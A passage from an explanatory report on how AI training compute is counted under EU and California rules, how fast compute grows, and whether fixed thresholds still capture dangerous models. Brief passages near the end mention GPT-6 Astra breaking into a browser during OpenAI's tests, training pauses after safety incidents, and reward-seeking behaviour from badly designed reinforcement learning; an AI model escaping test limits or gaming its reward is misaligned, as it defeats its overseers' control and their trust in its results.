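That is about 50% more than the 6ND estimate. The two architecture-based counts for V3 imply that its chips achieved only 35% to 39% of that peak during pretraining.

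An estimate based on dense models is likely to overstate an MoE model's utilization. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026) explains that as a dense model grows, it needs more chips to hold its parameters but also performs more computation per token, so communication between chips takes up a smaller share of the time. An MoE model needs many chips to hold its experts but performs little computation per token, so its chips spend much of their time waiting for data unless developers divide the work in a way designed for MoE. DeepSeek did this for V3 and reports that almost all communication took place while the chips were computing.

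The choice of peak speed can cause an even larger error. V3 used 8-bit numbers for much of its training, which the H800 can process about twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. With the 8-bit peak speed and 50% utilization, the estimate for V3 rises to 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the 6ND figure and just under the EU threshold. The number format doesn't change the legal total, because the Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision.

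A developer can avoid these errors by measuring utilization during the run and then subtracting repeated calculations, which the Commission does not require developers to count. To save memory, training software often discards intermediate results and recalculates them during the backward pass. If it recalculates all of them, it repeats the forward pass, and the chips perform about eight operations per parameter for each token instead of six.

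Developers must document their method and assumptions, and those who notify the Commission must report total training compute to two significant figures. The Joint Research Centre's *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes the study by Erben and colleagues, finds that training compute remains hard to estimate for complex architectures and that developers need standard methods.

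### Images and separately trained encoders

When a single network processes text and images from its first layer, the 6ND rule applies with image patches counted as tokens. Ten billion images of 256 tokens each add 2.56 trillion tokens. Training a model with 37 billion active parameters on them takes about 5.7 × 10^23 FLOP. Doubling the width and height of every image would quadruple that to 2.3 × 10^24.

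A model with a separate image encoder needs a separate calculation for each part. If developers train both parts, the total is

C ≈ 6 N_lang D_all + 6 N_enc D_img,

where N_lang and N_enc are the active parameters of the language model and the encoder, D_all is the number of tokens that reach the language model, including the encoder's output, and D_img is the number of image patches that reach the encoder.

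Developers often freeze one part of a model, keeping its parameters fixed while they train the rest. A frozen encoder needs only the forward pass, which takes two operations per parameter for each patch. A frozen language model behind a trainable encoder needs about four operations per parameter for each token, because the software still has to trace the error back through it to reach the encoder. Applying 6ND to the whole system would overstate the compute in both cases.

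The image encoder has usually been trained separately beforehand. The Commission asks developers who build existing weights into a model to include the compute used to train those weights. This should cover image encoders, although the Commission doesn't name them. The addition is normally small. An encoder with 1 billion parameters, trained on the ten billion images above, would add about 1.5 × 10^22 FLOP, or 0.15% of the EU threshold. The rule matters more when a company adds vision to an existing language model, because the company must then include all the compute used to train the language model.

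### Which operations the law counts

The Commission's guidelines are not binding on developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, the same model can have different compute totals for two thresholds. The total for the 10^25 systemic-risk threshold generally includes all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. The total for the 10^23 threshold, which helps determine whether a model is general-purpose, includes only compute that directly contributes to changing the model's parameters.

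California's definition is much shorter. In AGORA's copy of SB 53, the total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer makes. New York's definition is the same. The table shows what developers must include under the Commission's rules for the 10^25 threshold and under California's law.

| Computation | EU guidelines | California's SB 53 |
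|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data | Yes, including discarded samples | Not mentioned |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of merged or reused weights | Yes | Yes for a foundation model that the developer modifies; merging not mentioned |
| Training the larger model used in distillation | No | Not mentioned |
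| Training reward models | No | Not mentioned |
| Research that yields only lessons for people | No | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No | Not mentioned |

If a developer generates 100 private examples and trains on the best 10, the Commission counts the computation for all 100. This can add a lot in reinforcement learning, where a model produces many outputs. If the developer trains on a quarter of the tokens the model generates, each token used in training takes 4 × 2N operations for generation and 6N for training. The total is 14N, more than twice what the 6ND rule gives. The Commission's general rule should include the generation. California counts reinforcement learning without specifying its parts, though the natural reading would also include generation. Neither text addresses the computation used to run a reward model, as opposed to training it.

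European rules only partly settle how to count the compute used in distillation. Suppose a developer uses 10^26 FLOP to train a large model with 100 billion active parameters, then uses that model to generate a trillion tokens of private training data for a smaller one. The Commission counts the 2 × 10^23 FLOP used to generate the data towards the smaller model's total, but not the 10^26 FLOP used to train the larger model. DeepSeek distilled some reasoning ability into V3 from a model in its R1 series. Its cost table lists 5,000 chip-hours for V3's post-training and has no separate entry for generating R1's answers, so outsiders can't tell whether the total follows the Commission's counting rule.

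The EU guidelines also don't clearly say whether discarded training runs count. Suppose a company trains four versions of a model with 4 × 10^24 FLOP each. If it averages their weights, all four runs count and the total is 1.6 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. If it releases only the best version, the total is 4 × 10^24, below the threshold, unless the other three runs count too. Those runs resemble discarded samples, because the company needed all four to find the best one, but they also resemble research that only teaches the researchers something.

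Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* lists uncertainty about how to calculate FLOP among its objections to compute thresholds. The Commission has since resolved much of that uncertainty for Europe. In California, two developers with the same records could still report different totals in good faith, especially if they use a lot of synthetic data.

### When a developer or another company modifies a model

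The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as starting with its large pretraining run, and the compute for everything the developer does to the model afterwards counts towards the same total. A model released at 9 × 10^24 FLOP can therefore cross the threshold through later updates. The developer must track the total and notify the Commission if it expects the model to cross the threshold.

Another company that modifies the model becomes legally responsible for it as a provider only if the change is significant. The Commission's indicative test is whether the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. For V3, a third is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, or further training on almost 5 trillion tokens. DeepSeek built R1 from V3's base model. If post-training accounted for 20% of R1's total compute, as Erben and colleagues estimate, it took about a quarter as much compute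 as V3's original training, so another company could have done the same work without becoming a provider under this test.

The European Commission expects modifiers to become providers only in exceptional circumstances, according to its *General FAQ*. A modifier that becomes a provider has documentation and copyright duties only for its own changes. If the original model was classed as posing systemic risk, the modified model is presumed to pose it too, and the modifier must notify the Commission and assess the risks.

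The test is relative because training on the same additional data takes more compute in a larger model, so a fixed limit would allow less extra training on large models than on small ones. A modifier that cannot find out or estimate the original total must instead use a third of the relevant legal threshold, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for a model with systemic risk. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, a company that knew this could use up to 10^26 FLOP before becoming a provider, thirty times as much as a company that did not. Developers who keep their compute secret therefore make it more likely that their customers will have duties under the act.

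Fine-tuning can change a model's capabilities substantially with far less than a third of its original compute. The small mathematics model that Erben and colleagues cite improved greatly after fine-tuning with about 2%. A similar amount of fine-tuning could add a hazardous skill or remove safeguards. The Commission describes the one-third test as indicative, so it could still treat a modification below that threshold as significant, but the company making the modification would have little warning.

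SB 53 has no equivalent test. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 3 × 10^25. The total is 1.1 × 10^26, which appears to make it a frontier model. But a frontier developer is a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing power to reach the threshold, and neither company has used that much itself. Under a literal reading, the model would be a frontier model with no frontier developer. A court might instead attribute the total to the second company, since the act counts the original training run when a developer modifies an earlier model.

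### Whether MoE lets capable models slip under the threshold

V3 is a strong example for critics of compute thresholds. In DeepSeek's own tests, it performed about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, leading closed models of 2024, though it scored lower on factual knowledge in English. It also outperformed other open-source models, including Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that was Meta's largest at the time and took more than ten times as much compute to train. By these results, the EU's presumption covers Llama 3.1 405B but not the more capable V3. MoE accounts for only part of the difference, because the two models also had different data, training methods and post-training.

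Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that the law is meant to measure how much computation a developer uses for training, not the model's size. The advantages Heim and Koessler see in compute, such as early and verifiable counting, also apply to MoE models. The estimate in *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* also predicted about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. The low total is therefore consistent with training that really did use little computation, and does not come from a flaw in how the formula treats experts.

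Counting total parameters instead would overstate training compute. A model with 117 billion total and 5.1 billion active parameters, the size of gpt-oss-120b, would take about 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP to train on 15 trillion tokens. The formula would give 1.05 × 10^25 if N were the total, and the EU would presume that the model posed systemic risk even though its training took less than a twentieth of the threshold. Developers could also reduce the legal total by removing experts that had added almost no compute.

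The reply is convincing about how to count compute but does not justify the current threshold. The threshold is meant to identify highly capable models. If MoE reduces the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of seven, an MoE model needs only about 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP to match a dense model at the threshold. Lowering the threshold to that level would cover V3, but also many weak dense models. A separate threshold for MoE would be hard to set because the saving depends on the share of active experts and the size of the training run. It makes more sense for the Commission to use its power to designate a few unusually capable models individually.

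MoE mainly helps developers with limited budgets stay below the threshold. A company with enough chips for 10^26 operations can use the savings to train a better model with the same total compute, and has a commercial reason to do so. Cohere, which has since released MoE models, warned that thresholds could encourage developers to game them. Using MoE is weak evidence of gaming, because it saves money whether or not a threshold exists. The exclusions in the EU guidelines give developers more opportunity to game the threshold. A developer could leave a large model unreleased and distil it into a smaller one, whose legal total would omit the compute used to train the larger model. It could also publish its synthetic data and argue that the compute used to generate the data no longer counts.

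## How fast computing power for AI is growing and what could slow it

Since 2020, developers have increased the compute they use to train leading language models about fivefold each year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. The legal thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 operations stay fixed unless officials or legislators change them, so more models pass them every year. The fivefold growth will be hard to sustain because worldwide sales of AI computing power are growing only about 2.5-fold a year.

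Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, finds that nearly every major frontier AI regulation then in force or in draft assumes this growth will keep making models more capable. The reasoning is that developers can buy more and better chips, run them for longer, and find algorithms that learn more from each operation. All of these lower a model's prediction error, and lower error has often brought new abilities.

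### The parts of training compute

The hardware-based count calculates training compute by multiplying the number of chips, the training time, the peak speed per chip and utilization, so the growth rates of these factors also multiply. Epoch AI estimated those rates for the largest models released since 2018.

| Part | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of the hardware | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x |
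| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x |
| All three combined, where all are known | 4.27x | 3.58x to 4.93x |
| Training compute, estimated directly | 4.17x | 3.74x to 4.62x |

Multiplying the first three rates gives only 1.41 × 1.69 × 1.53 = 3.65. This is too low because each rate comes from a different set of models, as developers rarely disclose the hardware, the number of chips and the length of the run for the same model. On a logarithmic scale, the number of chips accounts for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster hardware for the rest. Epoch AI left out utilization, which rose by perhaps 1.1x a year, because it had data on only 22 models.

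The newer figure of 5x a year covers growth since 2020, and Epoch AI gives it a 90% interval of 4x to 6x. As a rough check, training costs have grown by 3.5x a year and performance per dollar by 1.49x, which multiply to about 5.2x.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this pace. A developer who starts earlier gets more computing time but has to use older chips and algorithms. Suppose algorithms improve by 3x a year and hardware performance per dollar by 1.35x, for a combined 4.05x. If the finishing date is fixed, the useful training from a run of T years is proportional to T/4.05^T. This is largest when T = 1/ln 4.05, or about 0.71 years, so a developer planning a run longer than 8.6 months would do better to start later.

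Epoch AI also arrives at 8.6 months, with a range of 6.1 to 14.2. It finds that runs have lengthened by about 1.4x a year since 2020 and expects them to reach the limit around May 2027, with a range of August 2025 to September 2029. If everything else continued as before, growth in training compute would then fall from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Over three years, that is 46-fold growth instead of 125-fold. Developers could make up the difference by building clusters faster or spreading one run over several sites.

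### Effective compute

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same loss with fewer operations. MoE is one example, and better training data and settings often count as algorithmic progress too. Effective compute combines these gains with the growth in hardware:

effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency.

Algorithmic efficiency is set at 1 in a chosen starting year. If it reaches 3 a year later, a training run of 10^26 operations produces a model as good as one that would have needed 3 × 10^26 operations with the earlier algorithms.

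The table shows how large a developer's training run would be next year if its largest run so far took 10^26 operations. The low and high rows use the ends of Epoch AI's uncertainty ranges for both rates.

| Estimate | Growth in physical compute | Growth in efficiency | Physical compute | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 4x | 2x | 4 × 10^26 | 8 × 10^26 |
| Central | 5x | 3x | 5 × 10^26 | 1.5 × 10^27 |
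| High | 6x | 6x | 6 × 10^26 | 3.6 × 10^27 |

Most of the gap between the low and high rows comes from uncertainty about algorithms. At the illustrative scaling-law rate used earlier, the loss above the floor falls by about 27% in a year under the low estimate and about 42% under the high one. Effective compute rises steeply under all of these estimates, but prediction improves much more gradually.

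### Why estimates of algorithmic efficiency differ

Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from about 3x to 60x a year, largely because researchers have measured different things.

The estimate of 3x comes from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues at Epoch AI. They compared language models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated how much compute was needed to reach the same performance at predicting standard test texts. The amount halved about every eight months, a nearly threefold reduction each year. The study covers pretraining, so it doesn't measure improvements in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

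Researchers at the same organisation estimated about 6x in a 2025 study. They put the results of many benchmarks on a single scale and estimated how fast the compute needed for a given score was falling. This method captures gains from better post-training, along with anything else that raises test scores, such as training data that resembles the tests.

The researcher Aaron Scher estimated that the training compute needed to reach a given level of ability fell 16x to 60x a year for models from 2023 to 2025. For each level, he drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with less training compute than any model before them. The lower figure is the median trend and the higher one is a weighted average. Scher described the analysis as quick and possibly mistaken. It also measures how fast developers catch up with a level that someone has already reached. They can copy published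 methods or distil a stronger model, whose own training compute isn't counted in their total.

The leading companies cannot learn from a stronger model that does not exist yet, so multiplying 5x by 60x to get a 300x yearly gain in effective compute would be wrong for them. The 3x estimate suits forecasts of pretraining at the frontier, and 6x may be closer once post-training matters. Scher's range is more relevant to how soon a smaller company could reproduce last year's best model, although it rests on the least data.

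### GPT-5 and the growth of reinforcement learning

The fivefold trend describes the models with the most training compute, which are not always the most capable. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models from the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. At 5x a year, compute would have grown about 56-fold over that period.

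GPT-5 probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released earlier the same year. Each earlier GPT generation had used roughly 100 times as much as the one before. To continue that pattern, GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 operations for pretraining alone, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

Until 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. New methods for training reasoning models then made post-training much more productive. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer that once needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training could get the same overall performance with $20 million of pretraining and no extra post-training. The figures are rough, and the saving varies between benchmarks.

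OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI suggests that OpenAI lacked the time, because each increase in post-training requires many experiments and suitable training tasks, and Anthropic was already ahead in coding. OpenAI therefore did as much post-training as it could on a smaller model.

One estimate put the growth of compute for reinforcement learning, a kind of post-training, at 10x every four months. It could grow that fast only because it started from so little. If it begins at 1% of pretraining compute, it reaches 10% after four months and equals pretraining after eight. Another tenfold increase would then multiply total training compute by more than five. Epoch AI judged in September 2025 that this pace could not last much more than a year and expected GPT-6 to use more compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI does not publish its training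 compute, so outsiders cannot confirm whether GPT-6 Astra did.

### Compute for research and for users

A model's final training run uses only a small part of its developer's compute. Epoch AI found that final runs took a minority of research and development compute at all three companies it could examine, including the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai. Experiments took much of the rest. Epoch AI's estimates, which it calls quite uncertain, show OpenAI's spending on research compute rising from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. The final run for OpenAI's main model probably shrank over the same period.

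Inference has also been growing quickly. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while the arithmetic capacity of its chips grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of arithmetic capacity supported about 1.8 times as much agent work as the year before. Demand seems to have grown even faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of using a chip had risen by about 30% by May 2026.

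Training and inference compete for the same chips in the short run, but as users demand more inference, a company earns more revenue and can rent more chips for later training. Either use can grow without the other, so a company that has tripled its total compute hasn't necessarily trained a model three times as large.

### Clusters and capital spending

The largest computing clusters have grown more slowly than training compute. According to Epoch AI, the record for a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3x a year. Epoch AI estimates that the performance of leading AI supercomputers has grown by 2.5x a year since 2019. Longer training runs and better use of the chips account for part of the difference.

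The largest known site in November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, with the computing capacity of about 1.5 million H100 chips. At 40% of peak speed, that many H100s would perform 10^26 operations in about two days. In 90 days they would perform about 4.6 × 10^27, roughly nine times the compute used to train Grok 4, the largest training run for which Epoch AI has an estimate. In practice, companies divide such sites among training, experiments and serving users.

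Meta expects its Hyperion site to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028. That would be about 2.5 times the present record after 14 months, short of the fourfold increase that doubling every seven months would give. The record could still stay on trend if another company built a larger site.

Axios' *AI's compute wars* (April 2026) put the year's expected capital spending on AI by the largest cloud companies at nearly $700 billion. Some of this money goes to leases, power contracts and upkeep rather than new chips. Epoch AI's estimate for the whole industry was nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The cloud companies were increasing their spending by about 70% a year. If performance per dollar also improves by 1.49x a year, the companies can buy about 2.5 times as much new computing power each year as the year before, which matches the growth in chip sales.

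Chip sales grew by about 6x in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, and by 2.5x a year from 2024. Epoch AI sees signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

### How many models will pass the thresholds

Kumar and Manning forecast the number of models above each threshold, starting from the world's supply of compute. They assume that compute for all AI work grows by about 4.1x a year. To get this figure, they average two estimates, 6.3x from past training runs and 3.4x from a forecast of chip production and use, and give the lower one three times as much weight. They assign 40% of the total compute to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028.

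They then divide the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models within a factor of ten of the year's largest used about 90% of all training compute, and each tenfold size range below that used roughly a tenth as much as the range above it. The largest model uses between 5% and 50% of the total in most of their simulations. They draw models at random from each size range until the compute for that range runs out, and repeat the process 1,000 times. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

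| Cumulative models by the end of | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 | Above 10^27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 (0–0) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

A threshold that moved with the largest training run would cover a much steadier number of models. Suppose it covered every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest run so far. The median forecast is that 14 to 16 new models a year would qualify from 2025 to 2028. If the largest run used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, the threshold would be 5 × 10^25, and it would rise to 2.5 × 10^26 when the largest run reached 2.5 × 10^27. A regulator would need about the same staff each year, but dangerous models could drop out of the class as the threshold rose. Developers would also need to know the size of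 the largest run, which its owner may keep secret.

Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020 through 2023, and the actual model counts all fell within the 90% intervals. This is a weak test because the intervals were wide and the method drew on data from the same years. For 2021, for example, the median estimate was 9 models within a factor of ten of the largest, while the actual count was 19.

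A separate forecast gives similar results for the near future. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecast about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, against Kumar and Manning's 24. It gave about 10 in its conservative scenario and 80 in its aggressive one. For 2030, its median was 235, with a range from 61 to 528. Both forecasts rely on Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Epoch AI also counts a model and its post-trained versions as one, so it treats DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as a single model, but a regulator might count two.

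Public records are too incomplete to show which forecast is right. Epoch AI lists 33 models that are probably above 10^25 and another 22 that might be, but its newest entries date from mid-2025. The 33 are consistent with a forecast of 45 by the end of that year. Only two listed models, Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4, have estimates above 10^26, and the estimate for Claude is speculative. Including Grok 4 would make three, which is the bottom of the forecast range of 3 to 11 for the end of 2025. No comparable count covers models from 2026.

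Eight of the 33 models have no numerical estimate of training compute. For several others, Epoch AI inferred it from benchmark scores, a method that is off by a factor of 2.2 on average when tested on models whose compute is known. The method gave Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 72B an estimate of 1.5 × 10^25 operations, which is above the EU threshold, but the true figure was 7.9 × 10^24, which is below it. Outsiders' counts of models near the threshold are therefore only approximate.

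### Power, memory, data and money

#### Power

AI computing worldwide draws tens of gigawatts, about as much as New York state, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. OpenAI's data centres had a power capacity of 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 and 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, which means it tripled each year. Their computing power quadrupled each year, because newer chips do more with the same electricity.

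OpenAI internally forecasts that its power capacity will reach the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, capacity would grow about 2.5x a year, which is slower than before but still very fast. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2028 must already be under construction or close to it. While preparing its 2025 forecast of model counts, Epoch AI found that its median and aggressive scenarios implied unreasonably high power demand by 2030, so it lowered its investment assumptions.

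#### Memory chips

AI chips need fast memory to hold a model's parameters and supply them to the processors. Three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of the most advanced kind, so a production problem at one of them could delay the whole industry. A shortage would especially affect MoE models, because they have to keep all their experts in memory.

Memory performance had kept up with computing power as of March 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips (the speed at which they can read stored data) had grown 4.1x a year. This figure covers only chips already made, so it does not show whether memory makers can expand production at the same pace.

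#### Data

Caputo cites an estimate that the world has about 300 trillion tokens of text, and puts the amount leading models used in early 2025 at about 15 trillion. If parameters and data grow at the same rate, training on 20 times as much text takes 400 times as much compute. If compute grows 5x a year, developers would run out of new text in 3.7 years, around late 2028. They could delay this by repeating text or generating synthetic data, but it could happen sooner if much of the remaining text is of poor quality.

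Based on 2024 press reports that large pretraining runs had disappointed their developers, Caputo suggested that pretraining was already running into this limit. Models have continued to improve since then, partly because developers shifted to reinforcement learning. But reinforcement learning also has a data problem, because the model needs large numbers of tasks with answers that software can check.

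#### Money

As of June 2026, the combined capital spending of Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on course to exceed the cash from their operations by the third quarter. After that, the companies have to borrow, use their savings or bring in outside investors. Lenders and investors then have more say in how fast the companies build.

AI developers can still fund their growing use of compute. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times as much as the year before. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) concludes from Anthropic's case that financing is unlikely to be the first thing to stop the growth.

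#### The training pauses of 2026

Safety incidents also interrupted training in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the company paused reinforcement learning on models meant for release for two weeks in August, and put its largest planned run on hold for longer. The Associated Press reported that in September OpenAI paused training of its latest models until it had better safeguards.

Short pauses have little effect on the long-term trend. At a growth rate of 5x a year, a company that loses two weeks falls about 6% behind where it would have been, and one that loses two months falls about 24% behind. Data centre construction continues during the pause, so the company can resume with more chips than before. A pause would matter much more if it lasted a year or if governments required it of every developer.

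### Will the growth continue?

The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord has argued in a series of essays that progress from compute is likely to slow. His main reason is that models learn far less per operation from reinforcement learning than from pretraining. A model learns something from every token in pretraining, but in reinforcement learning it may write thousands of tokens to learn only whether the final answer was right. Ord estimated from OpenAI's published charts that it takes about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning to match the gain from 100 times as much inference.

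Developers could afford such increases while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the budget. Ord argues that once it costs about as much as pretraining, they can no longer multiply spending on it by thousands. They can still spend more on inference, but that cost recurs every time someone uses the model.

Epoch AI agrees that the early growth of reinforcement learning could not last, but it expects developers to return to larger training runs, for which the new data centres provide plenty of room. *Trends in AI* describes the growth in compute, cost and power as set to continue through 2030. The leading companies can also take a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI and Anthropic probably used only 15–20% of those in operation at the end of 2025, and their revenue lets them outbid other users.

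That room is limited, as Josh You of Epoch AI explains in the analysis of who uses the world's chips. If the two companies start with 20% of the supply and quadruple their compute each year while the world's total triples, their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80% within five. After that they can grow only as fast as the total. If chips improve by 1.49x a year, the industry would have to multiply its spending by about 2.7 each year to keep the total growing by 4x. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, it would spend $2.7 trillion in 2028 and $7.2 trillion in 2029, about 7% of the world's current economic output. Josh You thinks this would be possible only if AI greatly accelerated economic growth.

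Ord and Epoch AI could both be right, because Ord's argument is about the return on each operation and Epoch AI's is about how many operations companies can afford. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities, which combines many benchmarks, has risen by a steady 14 points a year since September 2024, compared with 6 for models without the new reasoning methods. There was therefore no visible slowdown in results by late 2026. But the index doesn't measure the cost of each point, which Ord's argument predicts will rise.

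Continued growth through 2027 looks likely, because companies have already ordered the chips and started building the data centers. Growth of 5x a year beyond about 2029 looks unlikely unless AI revenue keeps rising at an extraordinary rate. The number of models above 10^26 FLOP would keep increasing even if growth slowed, because companies can train new models above that threshold every year on a constant budget, and cheaper chips will allow more companies to do so.

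## Whether training compute still picks out the dangerous models

More models will keep crossing the legal thresholds, but the most dangerous ones may not be among them. Developers need less compute every year to reach a given ability, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering models with abilities it once covered. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released that year, including some at the frontier, had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Nobody outside the company has verified this. If true, the threshold that California, New York and Illinois chose already misses some of the models their legislators had in mind.

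### How fast a fixed threshold wears away

Suppose an ability first appears in a model trained with 10^26 operations, and training becomes g times as efficient each year. After t years, a developer needs 10^26/g^t operations for the same ability. That number falls to 10^25 when g^t = 10, or t = 1/log₁₀(g). If g = 3, t is about 2.1 years.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | Time until 10^25 is enough | Compute needed after three years |
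|---|---|---|
| 3x | 2.1 years | 3.7 × 10^24 |
| 6x | 1.3 years | 4.6 × 10^23 |
| 16x | 10 months | 2.4 × 10^22 |

The 3x rate is Epoch AI's estimate for pretraining, and the 6x rate also reflects better post-training. The 16x rate is the low end of Aaron Scher's range for how fast developers catch up with abilities that others have already reached. That rate is hard to believe over three years, because a developer could then match a 10^26 model with less than a tenth of the compute that GPT-3 took in 2020. Another doubt, raised in the discussion of Scher's post, *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, is that the results vary widely and depend on choices that shouldn't matter much.

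A comparison of two well-known models fits the slower rates better. GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train by Epoch AI's estimate, and DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later, took about 3.3 × 10^24. If V3 were only as capable as GPT-4, the compute needed for that capability would have fallen sixfold, or 2.8x a year. But V3 did about as well as the newer GPT-4o in DeepSeek's own tests, so the true rate was probably higher.

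The cost of reaching a given ability falls even faster than the compute required, because computing also gets cheaper. At an illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, 10^26 operations cost about $140 million and 10^25 about $14 million. If each year efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.49 times as much computing, the cost of a given ability falls from $140 million to $14 million in about 18 months.

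The American threshold of 10^26 operations dates from the executive order of October 2023. Even if training methods become only 3x more efficient each year, the threshold would have to fall to about 3 × 10^24 by December 2026 to cover models as capable as those that 10^26 operations could have trained in October 2023. That is also below the EU threshold of 10^25.

A fixed compute threshold works for a law meant to cover the newest and most capable models, as long as the leading developers train above it. It doesn't work for a law meant to cover dangerous abilities, because a model that could help someone make a weapon in 2026 could still do so in 2028, when many more companies could afford to train one like it. The efficiency rates describe text prediction and general benchmarks, so the compute needed for a particular hazardous ability, such as correcting failed experiments with viruses,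 could fall faster or more slowly.

### What the training total leaves out

A compute threshold can also fail because the total counted under the law omits some of the computation that makes a system capable. Caputo uses the term "pretraining frontier" for the highest level of ability that developers can reach with their resources by scaling up pretraining alone. He argues that companies are going past that level by other means, such as letting a model reason at length before it answers. Regulators then can't identify the leading models by the size of their training runs any more.

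A model's training compute doesn't include the compute used to run it, which can vary widely. A model with 50 billion active parameters needs about 10^11 operations to generate a token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 10^14. A hundred attempts at the same problem, each with 100,000 tokens of reasoning, take 10^18. That is 10,000 times as much compute for the user's problem, with no change in the model's training total. When GPT-6 Astra broke into a browser in OpenAI's tests, it had 29 hours and up to 64 subordinate agents. The same model would have been a far weaker attacker if limited to one short reply.

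Caputo doubts that the EU AI Act can deal with this. The act refers to the cumulative compute used for training, and regulators would have to stretch that phrase quite far to cover reasoning. The act also regulates "models", although agents and other systems may replace them as the main source of risk. His essay predates the Commission's 2025 guidelines, which count reinforcement learning and the generation of private synthetic data toward training compute. They therefore resolve much of his objection about post-training, but they leave out the compute used when users run the model.

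Even when all training compute is counted, post-training can change a model's abilities far more than the compute it uses would suggest. In late 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a shared speed limit for the industry, based on pretraining loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist and a co-author of the 2020 scaling-law study, replied with data on several models. *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reproduces the data. The index in the table is Anthropic's internal version of Epoch AI's capabilities index.

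| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose by 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, while the loss hardly changed. A limit on pretraining loss would have restricted GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3. Kaplan found the same pattern in three versions of Claude Sonnet, whose scores rose from 130 to 140 while their loss stayed almost the same. He also warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, where badly designed rewards can train a model to maximize its score.

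Loss and compute are different measures, and a compute total that includes reinforcement learning would reflect part of the difference between these models. But a weaker model can also take more compute to train than a stronger one. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took less compute to train than the weaker GPT-4.5.

Sara Hooker, who led Cohere's research lab at the time, had made a more general objection in 2024. She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changes quickly, and that people who rely on thresholds overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. She recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and combining them with other measures of risk. The erratic results on individual tasks support her point about prediction. But a regulator can use compute without predicting particular abilities, as long as few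 dangerous models fall below the threshold, which is the condition McCandlish's statement directly addresses.

### Anthropic's claim about its 2026 models

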